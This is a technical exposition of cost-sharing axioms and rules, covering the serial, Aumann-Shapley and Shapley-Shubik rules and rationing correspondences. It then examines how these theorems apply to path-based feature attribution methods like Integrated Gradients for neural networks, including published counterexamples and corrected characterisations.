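Sundararajan and Najmi state versions of three of these axioms for machine-learning models. Their affine scale invariance also covers a change of zero point, so a temperature feature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. They call average-cost pricing "proportionality" and require it only when the baseline is zero.

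Friedman and Moulin prove that three pairs of axioms each characterise a rule or a family of rules:

| Rule | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average-cost pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order rules | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serial rule | no | yes | yes | no |
| Aumann-Shapley rule | yes | no | no | yes |

No additive rule that satisfies dummy can satisfy both axioms in any of the other three pairs. Any three of the axioms include at least one of these pairs, so no such rule can satisfy more than two of them.

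### What the conflicts look like in numbers

The serial rule's dependence on units can be extreme. For $x_1 x_2^2$ with demands $(1,2)$, the serial shares are $(1/3, 11/3)$. If we measure good 1 in units a tenth the size, the demands become $(10, 2)$ and the cost function becomes $x_1 x_2^2/10$. The serial path now goes along the diagonal to $(2,2)$, after which only good 1 moves:

$$A_1 = \int_0^2 \frac{t^2}{10}\,dt + \int_2^{10} \frac{4}{10}\,dt \approx 3.47, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^2 \frac{2t^2}{10}\,dt \approx 0.53 .$$

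Agent 1's bill is more than ten times as high for the same physical order. If agent 1's demand is $k$ in the chosen unit, its bill is $k^2/3$ for $k \le 2$ and $4 - 16/(3k)$ for larger $k$. The bill can take any value between 0 and 4, so whoever chooses the unit can produce almost any division of the cost. When $k is very small or very large, one agent's demand is met before the other's has risen much, and the serial path approaches one of the one-at-a-time paths.

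The Aumann-Shapley rule violates demand monotonicity. Suppose the cost is $\min(q_1, q_2)$ and agent 2 wants 3 units. Under the straight path, the agent with the smaller demand pays the whole cost. Agent 1 therefore pays 1 when it wants 1 unit but nothing when it wants 4, because agent 2 then pays the whole cost of 3.

The same problem arises without the sharp corner in the minimum. The function $z_1 z_2/(z_1 + z_2)$ behaves like a rounded minimum and is smooth everywhere except at zero. The table shows agent 1's bill for this function when agent 2 again wants 3 units.

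| Agent 1's demand | Total cost | Aumann-Shapley | Serial | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 2.70 | 0.27 | 1.95 | 1.35 |

Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, an agent who wants 3 units could order 27, throw away 24 and save almost two thirds of its bill, while agent 2's bill would rise from 0.75 to 2.43. Demand monotonicity is therefore hard to give up when agents report their own demands and can throw away what they don't need.

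To test the upper bound, suppose the first 50 units of a homogeneous good are free and every later unit costs 1, so that $c(z) = \max(0, z - 50)$. Agent 1 wants 1 unit and agent 2 wants 100, so the total cost is 51. Supplying both agents with 1 unit would cost nothing, so the upper bound on agent 1's bill is $c(2) = 0$. The serial rule charges agent 1 nothing, because agent 1 stops when the total is only 2. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges $51/101$, or about 0.50, because it treats agent 1 as buying at an even pace until the end. The Shapley-Shubik rule charges exactly 0.50, the average of 0 if agent 1 goes first and 1 if it goes last. Both charges break the upper bound, and the Shapley-Shubik charge also narrowly misses the average-cost price of $51/101$.

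The example also shows that the upper bound and average-cost pricing cannot both hold, because the upper bound requires agent 1's bill to be zero and average-cost pricing sets it at $51/101$. Which seems fairer depends on whether agent 1 has a claim to the cheap units or should share responsibility for the expensive ones.

### Why each pair leaves only one kind of path

With two agents, two fixed fees are enough to show how demand monotonicity restricts the path. A joint fee of 1 is due once agent 1 has reached quantity $a$ and agent 2 has reached quantity $b$. An alternative fee of 1 is due as soon as either agent reaches its quantity. On any path, the last agent to reach its quantity pays the joint fee and the first pays the alternative fee, so agent 1 pays exactly one of the two. On an average of paths, agent 1's shares of the two fees add up to 1.

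If agent 1's demand now rises, demand monotonicity means that neither share can fall, and since the shares always add up to 1, neither can rise. The probability that agent 1 reaches $a$ before agent 2 reaches $b$ therefore doesn't depend on agent 1's final demand or, by the same reasoning, on agent 2's. (These fees jump, whereas Friedman and Moulin assume smooth costs, but steep ramps serve the same purpose.) A single path must then follow one fixed route in absolute quantities, with each agent dropping out on reaching its demand. The serial path has this form, but the straight path doesn't, because its direction changes with the demands.

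Scale invariance fixes the path as percentages of each agent's order. If agent 1 has received 30 per cent of its order when agent 2 has received half, the same must hold for orders of every size. Friedman proves that, for any number of agents, averages of scale-invariant paths generate all the scale-invariant rules, and averages of demand-monotonic paths generate all the demand-monotonic ones.

The three characterisations then follow, at least for two agents.

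Under demand monotonicity, the order in which agent 1 reaches $a$ and agent 2 reaches $b$ can't depend on the demands, and under scale invariance it can't depend on the units of $a$ and $b$. The order must then be the same for every $a$ and $b$, so one agent receives its whole demand before the other receives anything. Averages of such paths are the random-order rules.

**Demand monotonicity and the upper bound.** Suppose agent 1 wants $s$ units, agent 2 wants far more, and the first $2s$ units are free. The upper bound on agent 1's bill is zero, so the fixed route must give agent 1 at least $s$ units by the time the total reaches $2s$. Swapping the agents' roles shows that the route must also give agent 2 at least $s$ by then. The two amounts add up to $2s$, so each equals $s$. This holds for every $s$, so the route is the diagonal and the rule is the serial rule.

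**Scale invariance and average-cost pricing.** Average-cost pricing fixes the shares when cost depends on the sum of demands. Scale invariance extends this to weighted sums, and additivity extends it to any cost that we can build from functions of weighted sums. For example,

$$6x_1x_2^2 + 2(x_1+x_2)^3 + 6x_2^3 = (x_1 + 2x_2)^3 + x_1^3 .$$

At $(1,2)$, both sides equal 126. If we count good 2 in half-units, the term $(x_1+2x_2)^3$ becomes homogeneous with demands of 1 and 4, so agent 1 pays a fifth of 125, which is 25. It also pays all of $x_1^3$, which is 1, for a total of 26 on the right-hand side. On the left, it pays a third of each $(x_1+x_2)^3$, or 18 in total, and nothing for $x_2^3$. Its share of $6x_1x_2^2$ must therefore be $26 - 18 = 8$, which makes its share of $x_1x_2^2$ equal to $4/3$. The straight path gives the same share, although this calculation doesn't use a path. Similar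 identities cover all polynomials, and polynomials approximate smooth cost functions.

The same descriptions of the paths explain the two remaining conflicts. One is that no rule can satisfy both scale invariance and the upper bound. If the demands are 1 and 100, the upper bound requires agent 1 to receive its full demand by the time the total reaches 2, when agent 2 has at most 1 per cent of its own. If good 1 is then measured in units a ten-thousandth the size, the demands become 10,000 and 100. Agent 2 must now receive its full demand by the time the total reaches 200, when agent 1 has at most 1 per cent of its own. But scale invariance requires the path, measured in percentages of each demand, to be the same in both cases, so the same agent would have to finish first in both.

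Average-cost pricing conflicts with demand monotonicity over the first unit produced. If both agents want 1 unit, average-cost pricing requires agent 1 to receive half of the first unit, on average over the paths. If agent 2 wants 3 units instead, agent 1 must receive only a quarter of it. Under demand monotonicity, however, the order in which the agents reach small quantities can't depend on how much they want in total.

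The right pair of axioms depends on what is being shared. Agents who share water or bandwidth already have a common unit, so the serial rule's lack of scale invariance matters little. But an additive serial rule has a serious defect when a plant makes two different chemicals, because the choice between litres and kilos would change how much each agent pays.

### The rationing rule behind each path

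Moulin describes the same choice in terms of scarcity. Let $r_i(T; q)$ be the amount that agent $i$ receives when only $T$ units are available and the claims are $q$. For homogeneous goods, an additive rule that satisfies dummy charges

$$A_i = \int_0^Q c'(T)\, \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial T}(T; q)\,dT .$$

The marginal unit at supply $T$ costs $c'(T)$, and agent $i$ pays for the part of it that the rationing rule would give to $i$.

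To recover the rationing rule from the bills, suppose the first 2 units cost 1 each and everything after that is free. Each agent's bill then equals its ration when 2 units are available. With claims of 1, 2 and 3, the standard rules give:

| Rationing rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Cost-sharing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Aumann-Shapley |
| Uniform gains (equal rations up to each claim) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Serial |
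| Random priority (serve in random order) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Shapley-Shubik |

Changing the number of units that cost money gives the rations at every other level of supply. The correspondence also preserves averages, so a half-and-half mixture of two rationing rules corresponds to a half-and-half mixture of their cost-sharing rules.

In rationing terms, the upper bound requires that agent $i$ receive its full claim $q_i$ once there is enough for everyone to have $q_i$. Uniform gains meets this requirement. With 3 units available in the example, it gives agent 1 its full claim of 1 unit, whereas proportional rationing gives it only half a unit.

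When goods are unlike, average rations don't determine the bills. If two agents each claim 1 unit, random priority and proportional rationing give the same average rations at every level of supply, so the bills agree whenever cost depends only on total demand. But for $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the straight path (proportional rationing) charges $(1/3, 2/3)$ and the Shapley-Shubik rule (random priority) charges $(1/2, 1/2)$. To price unlike goods, we have to compute the bills for each possible queue and then average them.

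Another standard rule in the rationing literature is uniform losses, under which all agents fall short of their demands by the same amount, except that no ration drops below zero. Its path raises only the ration of the agent with the largest demand until that agent's unmet demand equals the next-largest demand, then raises both agents' rations together, and so on. Moulin's *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods* (2000) shows that among the rules satisfying scale invariance and three other axioms, only the proportional, uniform gains and uniform losses rules give equal shares to equal demands.

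As a cost-sharing rule, though, uniform losses satisfies none of Friedman and Moulin's four axioms. When the first 50 units are free and the demands are 1 and 100, agent 1 moves only at the end and pays 1, which violates both the upper bound and average-cost pricing. When the cost is the minimum of two demands, raising agent 1's order from 1 to 4 can cut its bill from 1 to 0, as on the straight path, which violates demand monotonicity. Scale invariance fails for $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$, where agent 1 pays $7/3$, but only $4/3$ if we count good 2 in pairs. Scale invariance is weaker in rationing, where there is a single good and changing its unit rescales every claim equally, than in cost sharing, where each good can have its own unit.

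### Adding and removing agents

So far the set of agents has been fixed. Additivity and dummy would allow a rule that follows the serial path when the number of agents is even and the straight path when it is odd. Under this rule, two agents sharing the cost $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$ would pay $1/3$ and $11/3$. If a third agent joined whose order added nothing to the cost, the first two would pay $4/3$ and $8/3$.

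Friedman's axiom of dummy consistency, which requires that removing a dummy leave the other agents' shares unchanged, excludes such rules. This mild condition lets two-agent problems determine much of what happens in larger groups. If cost depends only on agents 1 and 2, agent 3 is a dummy, so deleting the third coordinate of the three-agent path must give the two-agent path. The same holds for every other pair. If every pair follows a straight line, so do all three agents, and likewise for the serial path. Friedman proves that the Aumann-Shapley and serial rules are each the only additive, consistent extension of their two-agent version.

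The Shapley-Shubik rule is different because it averages several paths. Suppose three agents move in the order 1, 2, 3 half of the time and 3, 2, 1 the other half. Within each pair, either agent goes first half of the time, as under Shapley-Shubik. But if the cost is $z_1z_2z_3$ and each agent demands 1, the last to move pays everything, so agents 1 and 3 pay $1/2$ each and agent 2 pays nothing. Under Shapley-Shubik, each would pay $1/3$. Friedman singles out Shapley-Shubik by adding scale invariance and anonymity, the requirement that shares don't depend on the agents' names.

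Full consistency extends the idea to agents who do affect the cost. When some agents leave and we account for their part of the bill, the rule should divide the remainder among the others as it did before. Friedman shows that this holds whenever the path satisfies a condition he calls associativity, and that the paths behind all three classical rules satisfy it. In a 1999 working paper, he also shows that an additive rule is fully consistent if it is demand monotonic and dummy consistent.

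Consistency has a competing definition, however. A rationing rule is consistent if, when one agent takes its ration and leaves, dividing the remaining supply afresh gives the others the same amounts as before. Koster's *Consistent cost sharing* (2012) introduces a matching definition for cost sharing, and answers an open question of Moulin's by showing that consistent additive cost-sharing rules correspond to consistent rationing rules.

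Random priority fails this test. In the table above, suppose agent 3 leaves with its 0.83 units. About 1.17 units remain for claims of 1 and 2, and agent 1's share under random priority rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The Shapley-Shubik rule is therefore consistent in Friedman's sense but not in Koster's. The proportional and uniform gains rules pass the rationing test, so the straight and serial paths are consistent under both definitions.

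### Weighted and mixed paths

All the rules in Friedman and Moulin's table except some random-order rules treat agents alike. Dropping that requirement allows many more paths. A weighted serial path has coordinates $\min(w_i t, q_i)$, so agents with larger weights move faster. The resulting rule keeps demand monotonicity because the route is still fixed in absolute quantities, but unequal weights break the upper bound. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 9, their demands are 10 and 100, and the first 50 units are free. Agent 1 pays 5, although its upper bound is $c(20) = 0$. Choosing weights amounts to choosing units, since doubling an agent's weight has the same effect on the path as measuring its good in units twice the size. Even the unweighted serial rule therefore contains an implicit choice of weights when the goods are unlike.

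A path can also be curved without losing scale invariance, for example $\gamma_i(t) = q_i t^{w_i}$, because the fraction of each demand met at time $t$ doesn't depend on the size of the demands. But this rule violates average-cost pricing. If two agents with weights 2 and 1 each demand 1 unit of a homogeneous good, and $z$ units cost $z^2$ in total, they pay $7/3$ and $5/3$ instead of 2 each.

Moulin's asymmetric rationing rules can combine strict priorities with weights. They divide the agents into priority classes and serve one class after another. Within a class, they use either the proportional rule or a weighted version of uniform gains or uniform losses. Asymmetric rules can still be consistent, as Friedman shows for the weighted versions of the classical rules in *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing*.

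A single-path rule also uses agent $i$'s marginal costs only along that path, so raising them elsewhere leaves agent $i$'s share unchanged. Friedman studied a strict version of marginality, the principle that an agent's share should follow its marginal costs, and found that none of the standard rules satisfies it. He constructed two rules that do, each combining infinitely many paths.

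## Do the cost-sharing theorems hold for neural networks?

Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients. The first is that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight path is the only path that preserves symmetry. They supported the first claim by citing Friedman's representation theorem, without giving their own proof, and remarked that a cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with the baseline at zero. Later authors found that both claims are false as stated and that each needs one more axiom.

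### Negative credits break the first claim

Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall and that shares are never negative. Neither assumption suits a network, because its output may be lower at the input than at the baseline, and completeness then requires at least one negative credit.

Lundstrom and colleagues give a small example in which the theorem's conclusion fails. Let $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, and take a path around three sides of the unit square:

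1. From $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, $x_1$ is 0, so the output stays at 0.
2. From $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, the output rises to 1 while only $x_1$ moves, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 1.
3. From $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, the output drops back to 0 while only $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets a credit of −1.

The credits $(1,-1)$ add up to zero, as they should. The method also satisfies the other three axioms, because its path doesn't depend on the model. But a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ has to keep $x_2$ at 0, where the output is constant, so both inputs get zero credit, and no average of monotone paths can produce $(1,-1)$.

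Sundararajan and colleagues describe their paths as monotone in the text but leave the condition out of the formal definition. If we allow paths that reverse, such as one around three sides of a square, the counterexample no longer refutes the claim. But the claim then has no proof, because Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths.

The previous section's rule, which doubles the serial shares and subtracts the straight-path shares, also follows a single reversing path. This path goes out along the serial path, back along the straight path and out along the serial path again. An economist can reject the rule because its shares can be negative, and nobody should be paid for placing an order. Negative credits are legitimate in attribution, so there we need another reason to reject it.

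### Non-decreasing positivity repairs it

Lundstrom and colleagues propose an axiom called non-decreasing positivity (NDP). They call a function non-decreasing from a baseline $x'$ to an input $x$ if its value never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$. If a feature is 5 at the baseline and 2 at the input, for example, the output must never fall as the feature decreases from 5 to 2. NDP requires that no feature receive negative credit for such a function, because moving features towards their input values never lowers the output. Both of the reversing paths above violate NDP.

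With this axiom, the theorem holds for continuously differentiable models with a fixed baseline. An attribution method then satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

The proof converts an arbitrary model into one that Friedman's theorem covers. It first shifts and flips the axes so that the baseline is zero and every input moves upwards. It then adds a linear function steep enough to cancel every downward slope. For example, $F = x_1x_2 - 2x_1$ falls from 0 to −1 between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Adding $2x_1$ leaves $x_1x_2$, which never falls. NDP makes the method's credits for $x_1x_2$ non-negative, so by Friedman's theorem they come from an average of monotone paths. Any method that satisfies dummy and completeness assigns credits of 2 and 0 for $2x_1$. Subtracting these gives the credits for $F$, which are $-3/2$ and $1/2$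 on the straight path.

Real networks usually have kinks, which complicate even completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that the network is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for models that are Lipschitz continuous and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Lipschitz continuity means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

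Lundstrom and colleagues similarly extend their own theorem to networks built from smooth layers, ReLUs (units that output the larger of zero and their input) and maximum functions. The kinks of such a network take up no volume in the box between baseline and input. Wherever the method gives credits, they come from the same average over paths as for smooth models, provided that almost none of those paths spend time on a kink.

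### The paths may not depend on the model

The theorem has a premise that is easy to overlook. Written out, the average is

$$A(x, x', F) = \int A^{\gamma}(x, x', F)\, d\mu^{x,x'}(\gamma),$$

where $A^\gamma$ is the path method for the path $\gamma$ and $\mu^{x,x'}$ is a probability distribution over monotone paths. The distribution may change with the baseline and the input, but it has to be the same for every model $F$.

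A method whose path depends on the model therefore falls outside the theorem, even if every path it uses is monotone. For example, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, a rule could first move the feature with the steeper slope at the baseline, and then the other.

| Model | Moves first | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F = x_1x_2 + x_1$ | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $G = x_1x_2 + 2x_2$ | $x_2$ | 1 | 2 |
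| $F + G$ | $x_2$ | 3 | 2 |

Each row adds up to the right total, and no credit is negative. But the credits for $F+G$ violate linearity, which requires them to be 2 and 3. By the theorem, a complete method that satisfies dummy and NDP must violate linearity unless its credits match those of some fixed average of paths. The Moulin-Shenker rule violates additivity for the same reason, since its path depends on the cost function.

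The theorem even allows a method to use the straight path for one photograph and a one-at-a-time path for the next, because the four axioms don't require the paths for different inputs to be related.

### Symmetry alone doesn't make the path straight

That freedom undermines the second claim of 2017. Symmetry preservation applies only to two inputs with equal baselines and equal values. It does restrict the path for such a pair. On $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the credit to $x_1$ is the area under the path and the credit to $x_2$ is the area above it, so most bent paths give unequal credits.

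A path can equalise the two areas by crossing the diagonal, for example by moving $x_1$ to $1/2$, then $x_2$ to 1, then $x_1$ to 1. Each input then gets $1/2$ for $x_1x_2$. But for $x_1^2x_2^2$, which is also symmetric, the same path gives $3/4$ to $x_1$ and $1/4$ to $x_2$. For smooth, strictly monotone paths, Lerma and Lucas prove that two inputs that share a start value and an end value get equal credits for every symmetric function only if they are equal all along the path. If they differ over some stretch, a symmetric function that changes only over that stretch gives them unequal credits. Sundararajan and colleagues had used the same strategy, but the function in their proof has two conflicting definitions in part of its domain.

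When two inputs have different values, however, symmetry preservation says nothing about how they should move. Lerma and Lucas use this gap to build a curved path that becomes straight when the two inputs agree. They state that their path is always monotone, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ its first coordinate is $4t^2 - 3t$, which dips below zero before it rises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner counterexample:

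$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

This path is always monotone. Two inputs with equal baselines and equal values have the same exponent, so they move together and symmetry holds. Inputs that change by different amounts have different exponents, and the path curves. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$ the coordinates are $t$ and $2t^4$, so

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 (2t^4)^2\,dt = \frac{4}{9}, \qquad A_2 = 4 - \frac{4}{9} = \frac{32}{9},$$

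compared with $4/3$ and $8/3$ on the straight path. The serial path is another counterexample, because it too moves equal inputs together.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which covers unequal inputs. If a function is symmetric in two inputs, swapping both their values and their baselines must also swap their credits. This doesn't single out the straight path either. Their example uses the straight path everywhere except from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, where $x_1$ changes first, and in the mirror image from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$, where $x_2$ changes first. The path with exponents also satisfies the axiom. Both are allowed because the axiom only requires that the mirrored problem get the mirrored curve.

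### Scale invariance forces one shape

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with scale invariance, in the form that covers changes of zero point as well as unit. If $T$ replaces one input $x_i$ with $cx_i + d$, for any $c \neq 0$, then

$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x), T(x'), F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

The adjusted model $F \circ T^{-1}$ converts the new reading back to the old one and then applies $F$, so it makes the same predictions.

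To see what this does to a path method, suppose first that every input differs from its baseline. We can then measure each input by how far it has moved, as a fraction of its whole change:

$$T_i(y) = \frac{y_i - x_i'}{x_i - x_i'} .$$

In these units the baseline is $(0, \ldots, 0)$ and the input is $(1, \ldots, 1)$, whatever they were before. The method therefore has only one path to choose, a curve $h(t)$ from $(0, \ldots, 0)$ to $(1, \ldots, 1)$. Every other path is a stretched copy of it:

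$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\,h_i(t).$$

In the rescaled problem, all inputs have the same baseline and the same value, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair. It requires $h_i(t) = h_j(t)$ for all $i$ and $j$, so $h$ is the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling stretches the diagonal, but it remains a straight line. If some inputs equal their baselines, they stay constant on any monotone path, and the argument applies to the rest. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry preservation and scale invariance.

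Each axiom excludes curves that the other allows. The path $q_i t^{w_i}$ from the previous section is scale invariant, but with unequal weights it treats equal inputs unequally. The path with exponents $(x_i - x_i')^2$ treats equal inputs equally but depends on their units. If we count $x_2$ in pairs, so that $x_2 = 2y$, the function $x_1x_2^2$ becomes $4x_1y^2$, the input becomes $(1,1)$, and the credit to $x_1$ rises from $4/9$ to $4/3$.

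The result applies only to methods that use a single path. The Shapley-Shubik rule averages several paths and also satisfies both axioms, as does any mixture of it with the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues had already acknowledged that their theorem doesn't cover averages, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using a single path on the grounds that it takes less computation. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't help determine which credits are right.

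### Three characterisations that don't assume a path

Other axioms single out Integrated Gradients among all attribution methods, including averages. One is proportionality, the average-cost pricing of the previous section, which applies when the model depends only on the sum of its inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, scale invariance, linearity, completeness and NDP. Dummy and symmetry follow from these five axioms.

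They admit that proportionality looks more natural for money than for features. If a return depends only on the total number of dollars invested, it makes sense to pay each investor in proportion to their investment. Few models just add up their raw inputs, but combined with scale invariance, the axiom also covers any function of a weighted sum, such as a single artificial neuron. It then requires each input's credit to be proportional to its weight times its change.

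Whether that is desirable is debatable. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, 3x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. Its output also goes from 0 to 1. The straight path gives $3/4$ to $x_1$ and $1/4$ to $x_2$, in proportion to their weights. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives each input $1/2$, because neither can activate the neuron alone. Someone who wants to know which inputs were necessary could reasonably prefer the equal split.

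Symmetric monotonicity, which comes from Young's work on cost allocation in 1985, is about slopes. It compares an input's credit per unit of change, $A_i/(x_i - x_i')$, across inputs and across models. If

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j} \text{ throughout the box, then } \frac{A_i(x, x', F)}{x_i - x_i'} \le \frac{A_j(x, x', G)}{x_j - x_j'} .$$

Another axiom requires that an input equal to its baseline get zero credit. For smooth models (strictly, real-analytic ones), Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity. The theorem does not require scale invariance or NDP.

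The running example shows how the axiom determines the credits. The slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $G = x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$. Applying the axiom in both directions shows that $x_1$ gets the same credit per unit in $x_1x_2^2$ as $x_2$ gets in $G$. Since $G$ depends only on $x_2$, $x_2$ gets all of $G$'s rise from 0 to $8/3$. It moves by two units, so its credit is $4/3$ per unit. Therefore $x_1$, which moves by one unit, must get a credit of $4/3$ in $x_1x_2^2$.

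In general, the axiom means that a method must average the slopes of all inputs in the same way. Call this average $L$. Completeness then requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x_i')\, L\!\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right) = F(x) - F(x').$$

By linearity, the left side is $L$ applied to the slope of $F$ in the direction from $x'$ to $x$. Any polynomial can be that slope for some $F$, and the only average that always returns the total change is the uniform average along the straight line. Symmetric monotonicity is therefore a strong assumption, because it excludes averaging different inputs' slopes with different weights, which a curved path generally does.

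The kinks in ReLU networks require changes to the axioms here too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add NDP or replace the slopes in the axiom with the effects of small finite steps.

In their last characterisation, a method is Integrated Gradients if it meets two conditions. It divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, as the straight path does, and its credits for a smooth model are the limit of its credits for the model's Taylor polynomials around the baseline. To extend the result to networks with ReLUs, they replace each ReLU with the smooth function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. The credits converge to those of the original network if almost none of the straight line lies on the network's kinks.

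| Distinctive axioms | Other requirements | Which methods it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation, scale invariance | a single monotone path | monotone path methods |
| Proportionality, scale invariance | linearity, completeness, NDP | all attribution methods |
| Symmetric monotonicity | linearity, completeness, dummy | all, for smooth models |
| Credit in proportion to exponents | continuity under Taylor approximation | all, for smooth models |

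Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published these results in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives the older version of the argument, listing symmetry preservation without scale invariance among the axioms that single out Integrated Gradients. It does warn that the method depends on assumptions, arguing that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. That is true of the first row of the table, but the other three rows don't presuppose a path.

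### Two later claims with the same flaw

Two papers from 2020 also imported cost-sharing theorems without a condition on signs. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan's *Attribution in Scale and Space*, which introduced a path based on blurring, claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, scale invariance and completeness.

Lundstrom and colleagues refute this with a path that goes once around the unit square, through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then along the diagonal to $(1,1)$. They stretch the same shape to fit other baselines and inputs, so the method is scale invariant. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the loop adds 1 to the credit of $x_2$ and subtracts 1 from that of $x_1$. The diagonal contributes $1/3$ to $x_1$ and $2/3$ to $x_2$, for totals of $-2/3$ and $5/3$. Scale invariance fixes the shape of the path but allows it to contain a loop. Adding NDP makes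 this claim true as well.

In the other paper, Sundararajan and Najmi tried to reduce attribution to cost sharing. They shift the baseline to zero, write the model as a difference $F^+ - F^-$ of two non-decreasing functions, and use linearity to split the credits between the two parts. They then treat each part's credits as cost shares. But they assume only linearity and scale invariance at this step, and these axioms don't guarantee that the credits are non-negative, as cost shares must be. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with one input, where the method reverses the sign of the input's credit, making it $F(x') - F(x)$. Completeness would exclude that example, but not the path with the loop, which also produces a negative share for a non-decreasing function.

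From this reduction, Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, scale invariance and proportionality. A different argument supports this conclusion better. If we also assume completeness, the weighted-sum argument in the previous section determines the credits for all polynomials, without any condition on signs. We need NDP only to extend this result from polynomials to the functions they approximate.

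### Hidden layers

Researchers also use these methods inside networks, to attribute the activity in one layer to the neurons in an earlier one. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending this use of Integrated Gradients, cites Friedman for the claim that only averages of monotone path methods satisfy the usual four axioms. This repeats the 2017 error, and adding NDP would again correct it.

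The post then adds an axiom for hidden layers, where there is often no reason to prefer one set of axes for the activation vector over another. If we rotate the axes so that the vector lies along the first one, the axiom requires that axis to get all the credit and the others none. For example, if the activations go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the vector lies along $u$ in the rotated coordinates $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. If the next layer computes $uv$, moving $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $1/2$ to $u$ and $-1/2$ to $v$, although $v$ is zero at both ends. The straight path gives zero to both. The axiom makes less sense for input features such as age and income, because nobody needs credits for a rotated mixture of the two.

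One commenter on the post rejects completeness and doubts that any sensible method can satisfy it. Another replies that credits need some bound like it to count as attributions. The theorems in this section can't settle that dispute because they take the axioms as given.

Hidden layers are another reason to take reversing paths seriously. As the inputs move along a straight line, the activations of a hidden layer trace their own path, which can reverse because a neuron can switch on and then off again. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance, an established method for giving credit to hidden neurons, is a path method that uses this path.

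Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 2. One hidden neuron has activation $h_1 = x$, while another, $h_2$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and falls back to 0. If the output is $h_1h_2$, the credits are

$$\int h_2\,dh_1 = \frac12 + \frac12 = 1, \qquad \int h_1\,dh_2 = \frac12 - \frac32 = -1 .$$

These credits are the same as in the first counterexample and violate NDP for the same reason. Here, though, they reflect something that happens as the input grows, because the decrease in $h_2$ lowers the output more than its earlier increase raised it.

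### The open conjecture about reversing paths

If we drop NDP, we are left with completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that the methods that satisfy these four axioms are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths have bounded length and may reverse direction.

The bound on length is necessary. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a path that circles the unit square $n$ times clockwise before following the diagonal gives $x_1$ a credit of $1/2 + n$ and $x_2$ a credit of $1/2 - n$. An average that puts probability $1/2^k$ on a path with $2^k$ loops, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, therefore gives $x_1$ infinite credit and $x_2$ minus infinity.

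Lundstrom and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require NDP. Under linearity and dummy, the credit for $x_i$ depends only on the baseline, the input and the model's slope in $x_i$. If two models have the same slope in $x_i$ everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on $x_i$, so $x_i$ gets zero credit for the difference and equal credit for both models.

The conjecture appears to be unproved as of October 2026. The closest recent work is *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), which uses the Riesz representation theorem to write every continuous linear attribution rule as a weighted integral. But its proof treats each feature separately, and the weights may differ between features. The conjecture requires a single distribution over paths that produces every feature's credit.

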